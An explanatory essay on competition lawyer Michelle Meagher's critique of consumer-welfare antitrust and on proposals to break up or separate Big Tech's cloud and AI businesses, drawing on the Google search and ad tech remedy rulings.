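# Michelle Meagher's case for structural antitrust remedies against Big Tech in AI

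## Who Michelle Meagher is and how she sees corporate power

Michelle Meagher is a British competition lawyer, author and campaigner who argues that competition law has come to neglect corporate power. She wrote *Competition is Killing Us* (2020) and co-founded the Balanced Economy Project, a Europe-based group that campaigns against monopolies. Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, lets authorities block mergers, punish cartels (agreements among rivals to fix prices or divide up customers) and stop dominant firms from abusing their position. Meagher belongs to a movement that wants to go further by restructuring the largest technology firms. The movement has turned to artificial intelligence, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computing power that AI developers need and also sell their own AI products.

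Courts and authorities have two kinds of remedy against a firm that breaks competition law. A structural remedy changes what the firm owns, for instance by making it sell a division or undo a merger. A behavioral remedy requires or forbids certain conduct but leaves ownership unchanged. net.wars' *Remediating monopoly* recounts that the US Department of Justice sought both in its case against Google's search business. It wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and perhaps the Android operating system, and to stop paying Apple, Samsung and others to make Google the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta let Google keep Chrome and Android and continue the payments. He imposed only behavioral remedies, barring Google for six years from making those deals exclusive and ordering it to share search data with competitors.

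### A merger lawyer changes her mind

Meagher came to her views on corporate power from within the antitrust profession. In *In Conversation with Michelle Meagher*, an interview with Michael Kades, competition director at the American think tank Equitable Growth, she says she was a Thatcherite as a teenager and wanted to spread free markets across the world. She studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and antitrust law at Georgetown, according to Competition Policy International's *Michelle Meagher*. She then worked for the global law firms Linklaters and Allen & Overy, for competition regulators in Britain and the United States, and for the World Bank's private-sector arm.

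Working on a merger of fizzy-drinks makers shook Meagher. In Common Wealth's *Michelle Meagher on competition and the firm*, a 2020 interview, she remembers working through the night to get the billion-pound deal approved and realising at four in the morning that all this effort was meant to keep fizzy drinks as cheap as possible. Lawyers on such a case spend much of their time on market shares. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a market of four equal firms scores 2,500, and 3,750 once two of them merge. The index doesn't measure what the drinks do to people's health, how the factories run, or who controls the rest of the food supply. Meagher still opposes letting a monopolist raise the price of the drinks, which she says would let a company tax citizens privately.

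She left practice for research and campaigning. In August 2026, ProMarket's *Michelle Meagher*, an author page on a University of Chicago website, listed her as a Senior Policy Fellow at University College London's Centre for Law, Economics and Society and as Senior Fellow on Monopoly and Corporate Governance at SOMO, the Dutch Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations. SOMO's *Michelle Meagher* also listed the SOMO post in September 2025. She probably still holds both posts, but neither biography is dated, so they may have ended.

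The Balanced Economy Project grew out of the book. Meagher's co-founders, including the writer Nicholas Shaxson, came from the tax justice movement, where they had spent about fifteen years explaining a technical field of law to the public. She told Equitable Growth that they wanted to do the same for monopoly. She thought that campaign groups outside the United States were fighting the effects of corporate power one issue at a time without noticing that they could use competition law, and that the authorities heard mostly from companies.

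### What competition law assumes

Meagher's main target is the consumer welfare standard, under which authorities judge mergers and conduct mainly by their effect on consumers, especially through price, output and quality. She traces it to the American jurist Robert Bork and the Chicago School, whose economists and lawyers narrowed American antitrust in the later twentieth century. She objects that authorities trying to find out whether a market is competitive ask instead whether consumers are well off. Since they cannot measure that directly, they look at price and output, and they end up treating low prices as proof of competition, for "how else would we have ended up with those low prices?"

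A company can cut its prices by getting better at making things or by pushing its costs onto somebody else, which economists call an externality. *Competition is Killing Us* opens with the collapse of a garment factory in Dhaka in 2013, which killed more than a thousand workers. A firm that squeezes its suppliers or staff hard enough may pass the consumer welfare test easily, because the shopper pays less. Meagher argues that much of what antitrust counts as efficiency would look like exploitation to anyone who also counted the costs to other people. This is how competition is "killing us", in her view. She can complain of both too little competition and too much because powerful firms escape their rivals while the pressure to cut costs falls on people outside the market transaction.

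Competition law also assumes that firms maximise profit for shareholders, and is concerned only with whether they compete fairly while doing so. Meagher says this narrow focus matters in merger cases. Merging companies promise savings, and authorities tend to assume that consumers will get them. But a company that exists to serve its shareholders will pass the savings to them if it can, and a merger that strengthens its market position makes that easier. She makes a similar criticism of "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new challengers eventually topple every monopolist, because it fails if the monopolist is allowed to buy the challenger. Her example is Facebook's purchase of Instagram, which regulators allowed partly because they thought a photo-sharing app and a social network did not compete.

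These complaints rest on an unusual view of the company, which she calls a "cartel of capital". The law allows people who pool their money in a company to coordinate prices and stop competing with one another inside it. But when Deliveroo's riders, whom an English court had classed as independent contractors, act together over pay, competition law treats them as a cartel. The law is therefore harder on cooperation among the weak than among the strong. In 2025 she concluded that authorities should bring cartel cases only against dominant firms. This would be a large change, because most price-fixing rules apply to firms of any size.

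Meagher thinks antitrust law once had a better purpose. In 2024 she discussed its history on the technology podcast Computer Says Maybe, in an episode about the American ruling that Google was a monopolist. According to the summary of the episode, *A $20bn Search Engine w/ Michelle Meagher*, antitrust began as a tool for governments to stop corporate power from consolidating, then shifted over time to competition and consumer protection, and monopolies thrived. In interviews, she adds that a company once needed a charter from the crown or parliament, which came with obligations and could be revoked. She admits that this system bred nepotism. General incorporation then opened the company form to everyone, without "any real safety valves". She likes to point out that the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, mentions neither "efficiency" nor "consumer welfare". That is good evidence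 that the consumer welfare standard came later, but it doesn't settle whether judges were wrong to adopt it.

According to the podcast's notes, Meagher also compares monopolies to a big octopus arm-wrestling itself. The notes give the comparison in one line, without explanation, but it fits the "cartel of capital" well. On that reading, the arms are businesses that seem to compete but belong to a single body, so someone who only counts businesses will see strong competition.

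### Balance of power

Meagher would replace competition with a balance of power. Part of her approach is a stronger version of familiar antitrust, in which authorities would block more mergers and unwind existing concentrations. The rest lies outside antitrust as most lawyers understand it. She wants to strengthen those who face powerful firms, through unions, cooperatives and civil society. She also proposes that an authority that finds market power should be able to impose stakeholder governance, which gives people other than shareholders seats and votes in the company. She acknowledges the limits of this idea. Volkswagen had employees and members of the local community on its supervisory board during its emissions scandal, but their presence made no difference, and nobody on the board represented the environment.

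Meagher (2025), in *The Neo-Brandeisian Movement Must Build an Informational Infrastructure To Sustain and Extend*, gave the theory a sharper form. The neo-Brandeisians take their name from Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who feared big corporations as a danger to democracy. American Bar Association's *Finding Common Ground* describes their aim as turning antitrust into a thoroughgoing attack on concentrated economic power, including its political side. Meagher counts herself among them, and distinguishes two ways of limiting a corporation:

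- Extrinsic limits restrict what a corporation may do, whatever its size. Most antitrust works this way, as do labor and environmental law. These limits often cost a lot to enforce.
- Intrinsic limits restrict what a corporation may be: how large, how long-lived, in how many lines of business. Early American charters contained such limits, and general incorporation statutes kept some of them. Pennsylvania gave companies twenty years of life and Ohio forty. These limits worked more or less automatically.

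In Meagher's account, governments have almost entirely abandoned the intrinsic limits, and recent reform has concentrated on the extrinsic ones. She therefore regrets that the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which places duties on the largest digital platforms, keeps structural remedies as a last resort and so leaves size unchallenged. She acknowledges that the distinction between the two kinds of limits is not absolute. For example, a flat ban on large mergers is a rule of conduct that works almost like a cap on size.

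Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times* chose the book as one of the best economics books of 2020. Meagher says that her attack on competition itself draws some of the strongest pushback she gets, and most reformers on her own side do want more competition. Opponents make a more damaging criticism of the neo-Brandeisians in general. According to Law & Liberty's *The Rotten Roots of Neo-Brandeisian Antitrust*, Brandeis discarded the information in market prices and then expected judges to balance competition against other social goods, which courts are particularly unsuited to do.

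Meagher's approach is more vulnerable to inconsistent rulings than those of many of her allies, because she wants courts to consider so many factors. A court that had to weigh the price of a fizzy drink against public health and factory conditions would have no common unit for the comparison, and two careful judges could easily reach opposite results. Intrinsic limits, such as a cap on company size, partly solve this problem because a judge applying one has nothing to balance. But someone must still choose the cap, and her published work gives no method for doing so.

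The evidence also has gaps. In the Equitable Growth interview, Meagher speaks of rising concentration around the world, but later asks for more research on concentration outside the United States, where she understands the data to be poorer. She also says that researchers have only begun to test whether monopoly worsens inequality, and that she knows of nobody studying its link with climate change. Her argument about how firms shift costs onto others is plausible, but she leaves open how much of that shifting comes from market power and how much any profit-seeking firm would do.

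### From corporate power to the AI industry

There is little about AI in Meagher's best-known work. Her book appeared two years before ChatGPT. Her closest comment in the interviews came in 2020, when she told Common Wealth that the scale of data is infinite and that voluntary codes will never change business models built on it. The 2024 podcast was about the cases against Google. Green European Journal's *Michelle Meagher* lists a July 2024 article on competition policy and sustainability. She does not mention AI in her March 2025 ProMarket essay.

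The detailed proposals come from people and groups around her. In the Balanced Economy Project report *Breaking Up the Giants of Harm*, Shaxson and Godfrey (2024) thank Meagher among others and take sole responsibility for the contents. People vs Big Tech's white paper *Beyond Big Tech* acknowledges her as one of some two dozen contributing experts. SOMO joined other civil society groups in asking the European Commission to intervene quickly in generative AI, according to its *Prevent Big Tech’s takeover of genAI*. These connections don't make the proposals hers, because an acknowledgment shows only that she helped or commented, and a fellow need not share every position SOMO takes.

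Her general views also apply to the AI industry, which has four main layers. Chips, especially those Nvidia designs, do the calculation. Cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy chips in huge numbers and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Customers use the models through applications such as chatbots and coding assistants.

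Many firms work in more than one layer, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and owns a search engine that it can use to distribute them. A joint civil society submission to the European Commission, published by the AI Now Institute (2024), explains why this worries competition lawyers. A cloud provider with its own AI products has a reason to give a rival developer worse access to computing power, or to steer cloud customers toward its own models. Denying or worsening a rival's access is called foreclosure. The submission cites a report that Microsoft threatened customers with data restrictions or higher prices if they built competing AI search tools, but acknowledges that some of the harms it describes are still hypothetical. *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, a law article that examines the same layers, also identifies factors that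 might reduce or prevent the risks.

Partnerships, as well as ownership, tie the layers together. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral have all made AI partnerships, in which a large technology firm supplies money or computing power in return for equity, revenue, exclusivity or access. According to the AI Now Institute submission, such deals would probably soften competition, because the developer cannot risk losing its supplier and the supplier does not want to damage its investment.

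Four measures against these ties dominate the debate, and Meagher's writing and remarks about companies in general contain a precedent for each. The first two are blocking mergers and breaking up existing concentrations, and she wants authorities to do both. The third is structural separation, which would forbid a firm that runs one layer, such as the cloud, to own a business in another layer that depends on it. The old charters she admires set a similar limit by confining a corporation to certain lines of business. The fourth is regulation as a utility or common carrier. She has suggested regulating more markets as utilities, and she counts common carrier regimes, which oblige a railway or telephone company to serve every customer, among the historical experiments worth recovering. She has not worked out in any of these texts how the measures would apply to a cloud provider or a model developer.

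## Why she and her allies prefer breakups to rules of conduct

Meagher's own complaint about rules of conduct, in her 2025 essay, is mainly the cost of enforcing them. Her allies have made the detailed case for breakups. The fullest statement is the Balanced Economy Project's *Fourteen reasons to break up dominant firms*, an article by Nicholas Shaxson and Laurel Kilgour, a startup lawyer who advises the group. It probably dates from 2022, since it describes the Digital Markets Act as incoming. Shaxson and Godfrey made the case at greater length in 2024. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

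1. A firm that runs a market and also competes in it gains by favoring its own business. A conduct rule forbids the favoritism but leaves the firm's reason for it in place.
2. The firm knows its own systems better than any regulator does, so the regulator must keep watching for as long as the rule lasts.
3. Monopoly profit pays for lobbying, which wears the rule down.
4. So the authorities should remove the conflict of interest by changing who owns what.

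None of these writers wants to break up every large firm. They accept that an aircraft manufacturer has to be much bigger than a bookseller.

### Conflicts of interest

Amazon sells its own goods on the marketplace it runs for other merchants. It can see which products sell well, copy them and give its copies better placement. A regulator could forbid each of these practices, but Shaxson and Kilgour compare that to leaving a hungry wolf in a children's playground and posting a sentry at every swing. They would remove the wolf by separating Amazon's retail business from its marketplace.

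Some former American enforcers agree. In the Brookings Institution's 2025 podcast *Big Tech monopoly maintenance*, Doha Mekki, a former acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said enforcers run into trouble when they let a monopolist keep the assets behind its power and expect it to act against its own profit. The host, Bill Baer, gave the example of Live Nation, which bought Ticketmaster after promising not to use ticketing and venues to reinforce each other. By his account, the government has had to intervene again at least twice because the company broke its promises. One merger can't establish a general rule, but this one illustrates the problem Mekki described, because keeping the promises cost the company money from the start.

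The technology analyst Benedict Evans objects that "we didn't make cars safer by breaking up GM or Ford"; governments wrote rules about how to build cars. Shaxson and Godfrey accept this for cars, and would break up a firm only where its misconduct results from its market power. That limit is sensible, but the movement doesn't always follow it. Shaxson and Kilgour predict that breaking up Meta, which owns Facebook, would curb misinformation everywhere at once. But they also blame misinformation on an advertising business model that rewards whatever keeps people online, and several smaller social networks could easily use the same model.

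Changing who owns a platform removes only the conflict of interest. An independent marketplace with Amazon's share of shoppers could still charge sellers high fees. Shaxson and Kilgour reply that nobody argues for breakups alone, and they would regulate some of the separated platforms as utilities.

Breakups may also destroy efficiencies, because a large firm can spread its costs over more sales and use one system for several businesses. Shaxson and Godfrey answer that in most sectors only small and medium firms still lower their costs by growing, and that dominant firms used up those gains long ago. They would treat growth through useful innovation as a reason to leave a firm alone, and growth through mergers as a reason to consider breaking it up. They also warn against careless division, citing Boeing, which sold core divisions to investment firms with bad results. Much of their case depends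 on the claim that dominant firms have exhausted their economies of scale, but they give it only one sentence. The claim is especially doubtful in AI, where training a leading model takes enormous computing power.

### The burden of watching

Conduct is hard to police when it happens inside an algorithm that only the firm understands. After fines failed, the European Union ordered Google to treat rival shopping services neutrally, but Shaxson and Kilgour say its changes still favored Google. Rules also weaken as people forget why they exist. After the financial crisis, Britain made its banks separate everyday banking from riskier business, but it later began loosening the requirement. On the Brookings podcast, Rebecca Slaughter of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that a breakup is the more conservative remedy, in the small-c sense, because the government can then leave the market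 to run itself. She added that a small divestiture can also fail if it doesn't change the underlying incentives, and that some cases need both a breakup and conduct rules.

Opponents compare breakups to unscrambling eggs. Supporters usually reply that companies divide themselves all the time. Shaxson and Godfrey cite an estimate that a third of recent merger activity has involved selling off part of a business, and they note that in 2021 Britain ordered Facebook to give up Giphy, which it had just bought. These are easy cases, and they offer little evidence about dividing a business that grew up as a single system. A company that splits voluntarily chooses where to cut, and Shaxson and Godfrey admit that such splits tend to leave monopoly power intact. Facebook had barely absorbed Giphy. The railways of Britain and Europe are a bad precedent. Governments divided them to encourage competition,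 and Shaxson and Godfrey themselves say in their report that most observers consider the results immensely messy.

Breakups also require supervision, because someone has to enforce the rules the same report recommends on fair access between the separated businesses. A breakup probably reduces the work, since an independent marketplace has less reason to cheat, but Shaxson and Kilgour's phrase "far simpler" is too strong.

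### Lobbying, networks and the next new thing

A monopolist has plenty of surplus profit to spend on politics, which competition would erode. It also gains more from a favorable law because it doesn't have to share the benefit with rivals. This is a good argument about incentives, but Shaxson and Kilgour don't compare lobbying before and after a breakup. Industries with many firms also lobby effectively through trade associations, so the companies created by a breakup might form one.

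Network effects raise a different difficulty for breakups. People use Facebook because their friends do, so if a court split it in two, users might drift back to whichever half got ahead. Shaxson and Kilgour accept that Facebook has the features of a natural monopoly, but see no reason why its owner should also own Instagram and WhatsApp. They would separate the networks and then require each to let its users exchange messages with people on other services. This works against a conglomerate, but where the monopoly is a single network or search engine, they have to rely on the requirement to connect with other services, which is a rule of conduct.

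The last common objection is that new technology will displace the incumbent anyway. Shaxson and Kilgour reply that American regulators let Google buy AdMob, its most serious rival in mobile advertising, in 2009 because they wrongly expected Apple to disrupt the market. Even if such a prediction comes true fifteen years later, the harm done in the meantime still matters.

### Standard Oil and AT&T

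In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil, which controlled most of the American oil business. Shaxson and Godfrey count 33 resulting companies, including the forerunners of Exxon, Mobil and Chevron. They also list Texaco, but it was a competitor. They call the breakup highly successful but give no figures for prices or output.

AT&T, the telephone monopoly, agreed in 1982 to a breakup that took effect two years later and created seven regional companies known as the Baby Bells. The company had to reassign 70 million customer accounts, 24,000 buildings and a million employees. Shaxson and Godfrey quote the economists John Kwoka and Tommaso Valletti on the "burst of technological progress" that followed. AT&T's breakup is the better precedent for technology firms because the company ran an integrated network and service continued when it was split.

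Then the pieces merged again. Exxon bought Mobil, and several Baby Bells recombined into today's AT&T. Shaxson and Godfrey say American telecoms prices are now among the highest in the world, and they blame lax merger control. They may well be right, but firms also merge because a larger network is cheaper to run, and the history alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, a breakup lasts only if the law keeps the pieces apart. Shaxson and Godfrey draw much the same lesson and would prefer statutes with broad prohibitions, modelled on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking for decades.

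### Google search

The Google cases put the argument before two American judges. In the search case, Judge Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers. The Justice Department and the states wanted an immediate sale of Chrome, an end to payments for search placement, and a conditional sale of Android. Google would have to sell Android if competition had not substantially increased after five years, unless it could show that its ownership of Android was not to blame. The Chrome sale was fairly modest for a breakup. Chrome's default setting accounts for 20% of American searches, and the plaintiffs' own economist expected the sale to move about 7% of the market to rivals.

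The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives Mehta's reasons for refusing both sales. In the 2001 Microsoft case, an appeals court had held that a judge needs a clearer sign of a "significant causal connection" between illegal conduct and monopoly before restructuring a company. Mehta found that Google's contracts had helped to preserve its position, but so had the quality of its search engine and years of investment, so he could not attribute enough of its dominance to its illegal conduct. Courts have also traditionally used divestiture, meaning a forced sale, to undo mergers, and Google had built Chrome itself. The plaintiffs had not shown that their conduct remedies would fail without a divestiture.

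The judge also thought the remedy reached too far, because the case concerned the American market and more than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States. Shaxson and Kilgour, by contrast, count a breakup's worldwide effect among its advantages.

Mehta's practical objection was more damaging to the movement's argument. He expected a Chrome sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky", because the browser depends on Google's engineers and computer systems for everything from security to storage. Much of the testimony on this came from Google's side. Google knows its own systems better than outsiders do, which makes conduct rules hard to police and also helps the firm persuade a court that those systems can't be split up.

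Mehta's conduct order went further than Google wanted. Besides banning exclusive deals and requiring data sharing, he limited default deals to one year at a time and made Google supply search results to qualified competitors while they build their own technology. But he rejected the plaintiffs' proposed rules against self-preferencing, retaliation and circumvention, the sort of rules a conduct remedy needs if the firm still has a reason to cheat.

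### Generative AI in the search ruling

Mehta wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case". No witness at the liability trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta saw AI both as a possible rival to Google and as a market that Google might capture by the methods it had used in search. He therefore extended the ban on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini app and its other generative AI products.

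Mehta did not accept Google's claim that AI had already made search competitive. Microsoft had built AI into its search engine, Bing, and believed it had closed the quality gap with Google on desktop computers. Yet no new distributor had chosen Bing as its default, and as far as he knew, Bing had gained no market share. Neeva, a search company built on AI, could not get enough distribution and left the market.

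Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* links the outcome to AI in its title. For Chrome, that link is weaker than the title suggests, because Mehta refused the sale on grounds of causation, fit and practicality, which would all stand if chatbots did not exist. AI may yet displace Google's search engine, and findings from September 2025 can't rule that out. But Mehta's evidence about Bing and Neeva favors Shaxson and Kilgour, because it shows that a better technology did not get far against an incumbent that controlled how people reached a search engine.

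### Google's advertising business

The advertising case suited the breakup argument better. Google runs the software that websites use to manage their advertising space (DFP), the exchange that auctions the space (AdX) and the leading tools for buying it. A Google executive, whom Shaxson and Godfrey quote, compared this to Goldman Sachs or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for this kind of website software and for ad exchanges, and had illegally tied DFP and AdX together.

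The Justice Department and 17 states asked Judge Brinkema to make Google sell both AdX and DFP, according to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026). They also wanted Google to publish the code behind DFP's auctions. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) lists this among the requests she refused. She ruled on September 2, 2026, and the court unsealed her reasons two weeks later.

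Brinkema called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya says Brinkema thought a breakup was too complex and expected data sharing and interoperability to achieve the same result. Brinkema also agreed with Google that courts do not order divestiture for illegal tying, and criticized the plaintiffs for not having a buyer ready. Interested companies had testified that they could not commit before inspecting the business. Montoya, who wanted a breakup, finds that criticism unfair, and she has a point, since few serious buyers would commit to a purchase of that size without inspecting it first.

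The plaintiffs had shown that Google tended to replace one unfair practice with another. Brinkema answered that structural remedies are not meant to guarantee that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again. She thus rejected the movement's central premise as a legal basis for a breakup, though she did not deny that the incentive survives.

AI counted more directly against a breakup of the advertising technology business than it had against a sale of Chrome. Brinkema acknowledged that AI had changed advertising technology less than search. Her version of the displacement argument relied instead on a forecast that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to dismantle the business.

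Her conduct order is still substantial. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google must connect its exchange and its website software to Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and submit live bids to rival software. It also may not rig its own advertisers' bidding. The order lasts six years, though the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen. The department adds that Google's executives kept offering new concessions on the witness stand. If so, the threat of a breakup probably improved the conduct remedy, which gives even skeptics of breakups a reason to keep the threat credible.

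The European Commission has taken the opposite view of the same conduct. It holds that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the problem, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

### What American courts will order

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the government's record in seeking breakups of major technology companies at no wins and three losses, with trials against Amazon and Apple still ahead. One of the losses, the FTC's case against Meta, failed before the court considered a remedy. The other two, both against Google, are better evidence of how judges view breakups, because in each the judge found monopolization but declined to order one. Shaxson and Godfrey wrote in 2024 that such a finding is enough to trigger structural remedies under the Sherman Act, but these rulings suggest it may only permit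 them. Two rulings are a small sample, and they aren't fully independent, since Brinkema drew on Mehta's. Still, advocates who want breakups soon would probably do better to seek new legislation than to rely on the courts.

The rulings are much less informative about whether conduct remedies work. Both judges decided what the law allowed on the evidence before them, and neither could observe the result. Mehta ruled in September 2025 and Brinkema in September 2026, so neither set of remedies has had long to work. But the burden of policing them is already apparent. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google complaining that enforcers want measures beyond what Mehta's order intended. Even in six years the results may be hard to interpret. If Google's share of search falls, the cause could be the order or the spread of chatbots, and if it holds up,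 Google will say that people prefer its product.

Higher courts may also change the orders. Both sides have appealed in the search case and asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. The enforcers want it to reverse the decision that lets Google keep paying for search placement, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge has filed a brief in favor of selling Chrome. In the advertising case, the Justice Department said in September that it was considering its options. By October, publishers in a separate lawsuit had urged a New York judge not to postpone their trial because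 of Google's own appeal, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

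## What the four measures would do to the AI industry

People other than Meagher have produced the detailed plans for applying the four measures to AI. Some of these plans would use powers that authorities already have, while others would need new legislation.

### Breaking up the conglomerates

People vs Big Tech collects several proposals for breakups. One would separate a technology company's data, cloud and "intelligence" layers. Another would split Amazon's warehouses and deliveries from its shopping site, and a third would reverse past mergers.

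Reversing mergers would greatly affect the AI industry, because the big companies bought much of what they now use. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a proposal from Vanderbilt University, lists many of the purchases. Amazon designs its AI chips at Annapurna Labs, which it bought for $350 million. Alphabet, Google's parent, paid $650 million for DeepMind, whose work helped produce its Gemini models. Microsoft bought GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for $7.5 billion and launched its Copilot coding assistant there. But old mergers can be hard to undo: Google has since combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, so there is no longer a separate company to sell.

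A breakup targets the advantages of combining businesses, especially cross-subsidy. Von Thun and Hanley (2024) give a fuller account in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, published by the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group. They point out that Meta could lose more than $40 billion on virtual reality and carry on. A company that can absorb such losses can also sell AI at a loss for longer than any start-up. They want governments to break up concentrations of power across all layers of AI.

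Meagher's own case is more abstract. In *Drei Antworten von Michelle Meagher*, an interview with the German foundation Schöpflin Stiftung, she says monopolies can "entrench their property rights", including the right to future profits. This helps explain why she wants to unwind existing concentrations as well as stop new ones, but it doesn't identify which units an authority should split.

American courts can order a breakup under the Sherman Act, but the Google rulings show how reluctant they are to do so. Authorities in Britain and Germany have a more promising power to investigate a whole market and impose remedies directly, including structural ones. Because they are investigating a market rather than a past offense, they do not have to show that a company's dominance resulted from illegal conduct. The case for selling Chrome failed on that point. SOMO and its allies want the European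 Commission to have a similar power.

In *Breaking up Big Tech*, Schinkel and van Oosten recommend "smart cuts" when breaking up a platform, which insulate its core functions with little damage to its network effects. The cloud is a fairly good place to cut by that test, since few customers choose a cloud provider because people they know use it.

### Separating the cloud from AI models

Ramzanali's draft American bill is the most detailed plan for separation. Twelve months after the bill became law, no cloud provider could own, control or hold a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models or applications. The ban also covers software as a service (finished programs that run in the cloud, such as web-based email). Owning a quarter of a company's stock counts as control. A smaller stake counts as a beneficial interest if it gives the cloud provider access to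 competitively sensitive information or influence over strategy. The separated companies could not share directors or staff. The FTC, the Justice Department and the states could all enforce the law, and injured companies could sue for triple damages.

The plan targets the conflict of interest that arises when a provider supplies AI developers and also competes with them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the cloud market and run roughly six in ten of the world's AI data centers. Each has also moved into the other layers, according to Ramzanali's September 2025 survey. The figure for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI comes from *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026).

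| Company | Chips it designs | Models and developers | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Tensor Processing Units | Gemini; 14% of Anthropic | Search, Maps, Android |
| Microsoft | Maia, Cobalt | Its own models; about 27% of OpenAI | Copilot, Bing, Office |
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Nova Act; $8 billion invested in Anthropic | Alexa |

Under the draft, a company that owns a cloud provider counts as one itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet would therefore each have to give up either their cloud or all their AI and online software, and would almost certainly sell the cloud. Amazon would probably find this easiest, because shopping and cloud computing are such different businesses. Microsoft could keep Office and its share of OpenAI, but would have to sell Azure, the cloud that runs them. Selling would be hardest for Alphabet, because it trains Gemini itself and builds it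 into most of its products, which probably share data centers and engineers with the cloud business.

Microsoft disputes that it belongs in the same group as Google. In March 2026, its chief legal officer, Jonathan Palmer, said that Microsoft and OpenAI still compete "vigorously" and that "only one company" is integrated across several layers (Crofts, 2026, *Microsoft lawyer warns AI shouldn't 'go the way of search'*). He presumably meant Google, which does depend less on an outside developer than Microsoft does. But Microsoft also designs chips, runs a cloud, develops models and sells applications.

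The draft bill leaves much integration in place. It exempts computing that a company uses only for itself, so Alphabet could keep its own data centers and continue training Gemini in them. Ramzanali acknowledges this, citing Meta's data centers as an example. The bill also lets cloud providers keep designing chips. In other places it probably goes too far. Azure lets customers use foundation models through its platform, but the bill forbids cloud providers from making AI models "available for use". Read literally, that would stop an independent Azure from offering anyone's models, cutting off one way small developers find customers. The ban also has no minimum size, so it would cover a small company that rents out servers and sells software.

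Twelve months is also very short, given that AT&T had about two years to carry out a breakup it had already agreed to. Ramzanali expects shareholders to gain from a split, since investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts, and a separate cloud provider could win customers who now avoid buying from a competitor. That may be true, but if the gain were obvious, the companies would have a strong reason to split without being told to.

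Congress has separated industries before. In 1906 it barred railroads from owning the coal mines whose coal they carried, and it later kept banks out of other kinds of business. The FTC's *Tech Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a collection of quotations from an event on chips and cloud services, lists structural separation first among its ideas for helping competition. Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a 2025 submission, asks the European Commission to make the three companies divest most of their cloud operations. Meagher comes closest to these proposals when she praises old corporate charters that confined a company to certain lines of business.

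### When a cloud provider gains by harming a rival

Separation is meant to remove a cloud provider's incentive to worsen its service to rival AI developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider sells its own AI model and also rents computing power to a rival developer. If it worsens the rival's service, the rival buys less and the provider loses 30 in cloud profit. But four of the rival's customers switch to the provider's model, each worth 10 in profit, so the provider ends up 10 ahead. A provider that owned no model would lose the 30 and gain nothing.

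The result depends on how many customers move. If three move, the provider only breaks even, and if two move, it loses 10. The incentive can therefore disappear even without separation. If the rival can switch clouds cheaply and its customers follow it, the provider loses the rival's whole account and gains no customers. The same happens if unhappy customers choose a third company's model.

Scarce computing power makes harming the rival more attractive to the provider. When other customers are waiting for chips, the provider can rent them the capacity the rival gives up, which shrinks the provider's loss of 30 toward zero.

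A stake in the rival has the opposite effect. Suppose the four customers were also worth 10 each to the rival, and the provider owned 27% of it, about Microsoft's share of OpenAI. The provider would then bear 10.8 of the rival's loss of 40, slightly more than the 10 it gained. So a partnership may protect the partner while leaving other developers exposed. It could even give the provider a reason to push those developers' customers toward the partner.

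Large developers can usually spread their work over several clouds. Smaller ones have less bargaining power. Ramzanali notes that moving large datasets takes time and that providers charge fees to move data out. The argument for separation is therefore strongest for developers that could not easily leave their cloud provider.

### Blocking mergers and partnerships

Most merger laws apply only when a deal gives one company enough influence over another. An AI partnership can bring many of the benefits of a takeover without reaching that point:

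- A technology company can buy a minority stake, which may come with access to the board and first refusal on later investments.
- It can pay for the stake partly in cloud credits, which can be spent only on its own computing power. The developer's investor is then also its main supplier.
- The developer can agree to use one cloud, or to license its models exclusively to one company.
- The technology company can hire a start-up's staff and license its technology without buying the start-up. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024, in a deal worth $650 million.

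Vaithyanathan counts eight deals between technology companies and AI developers that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all of the deals fell outside merger law.

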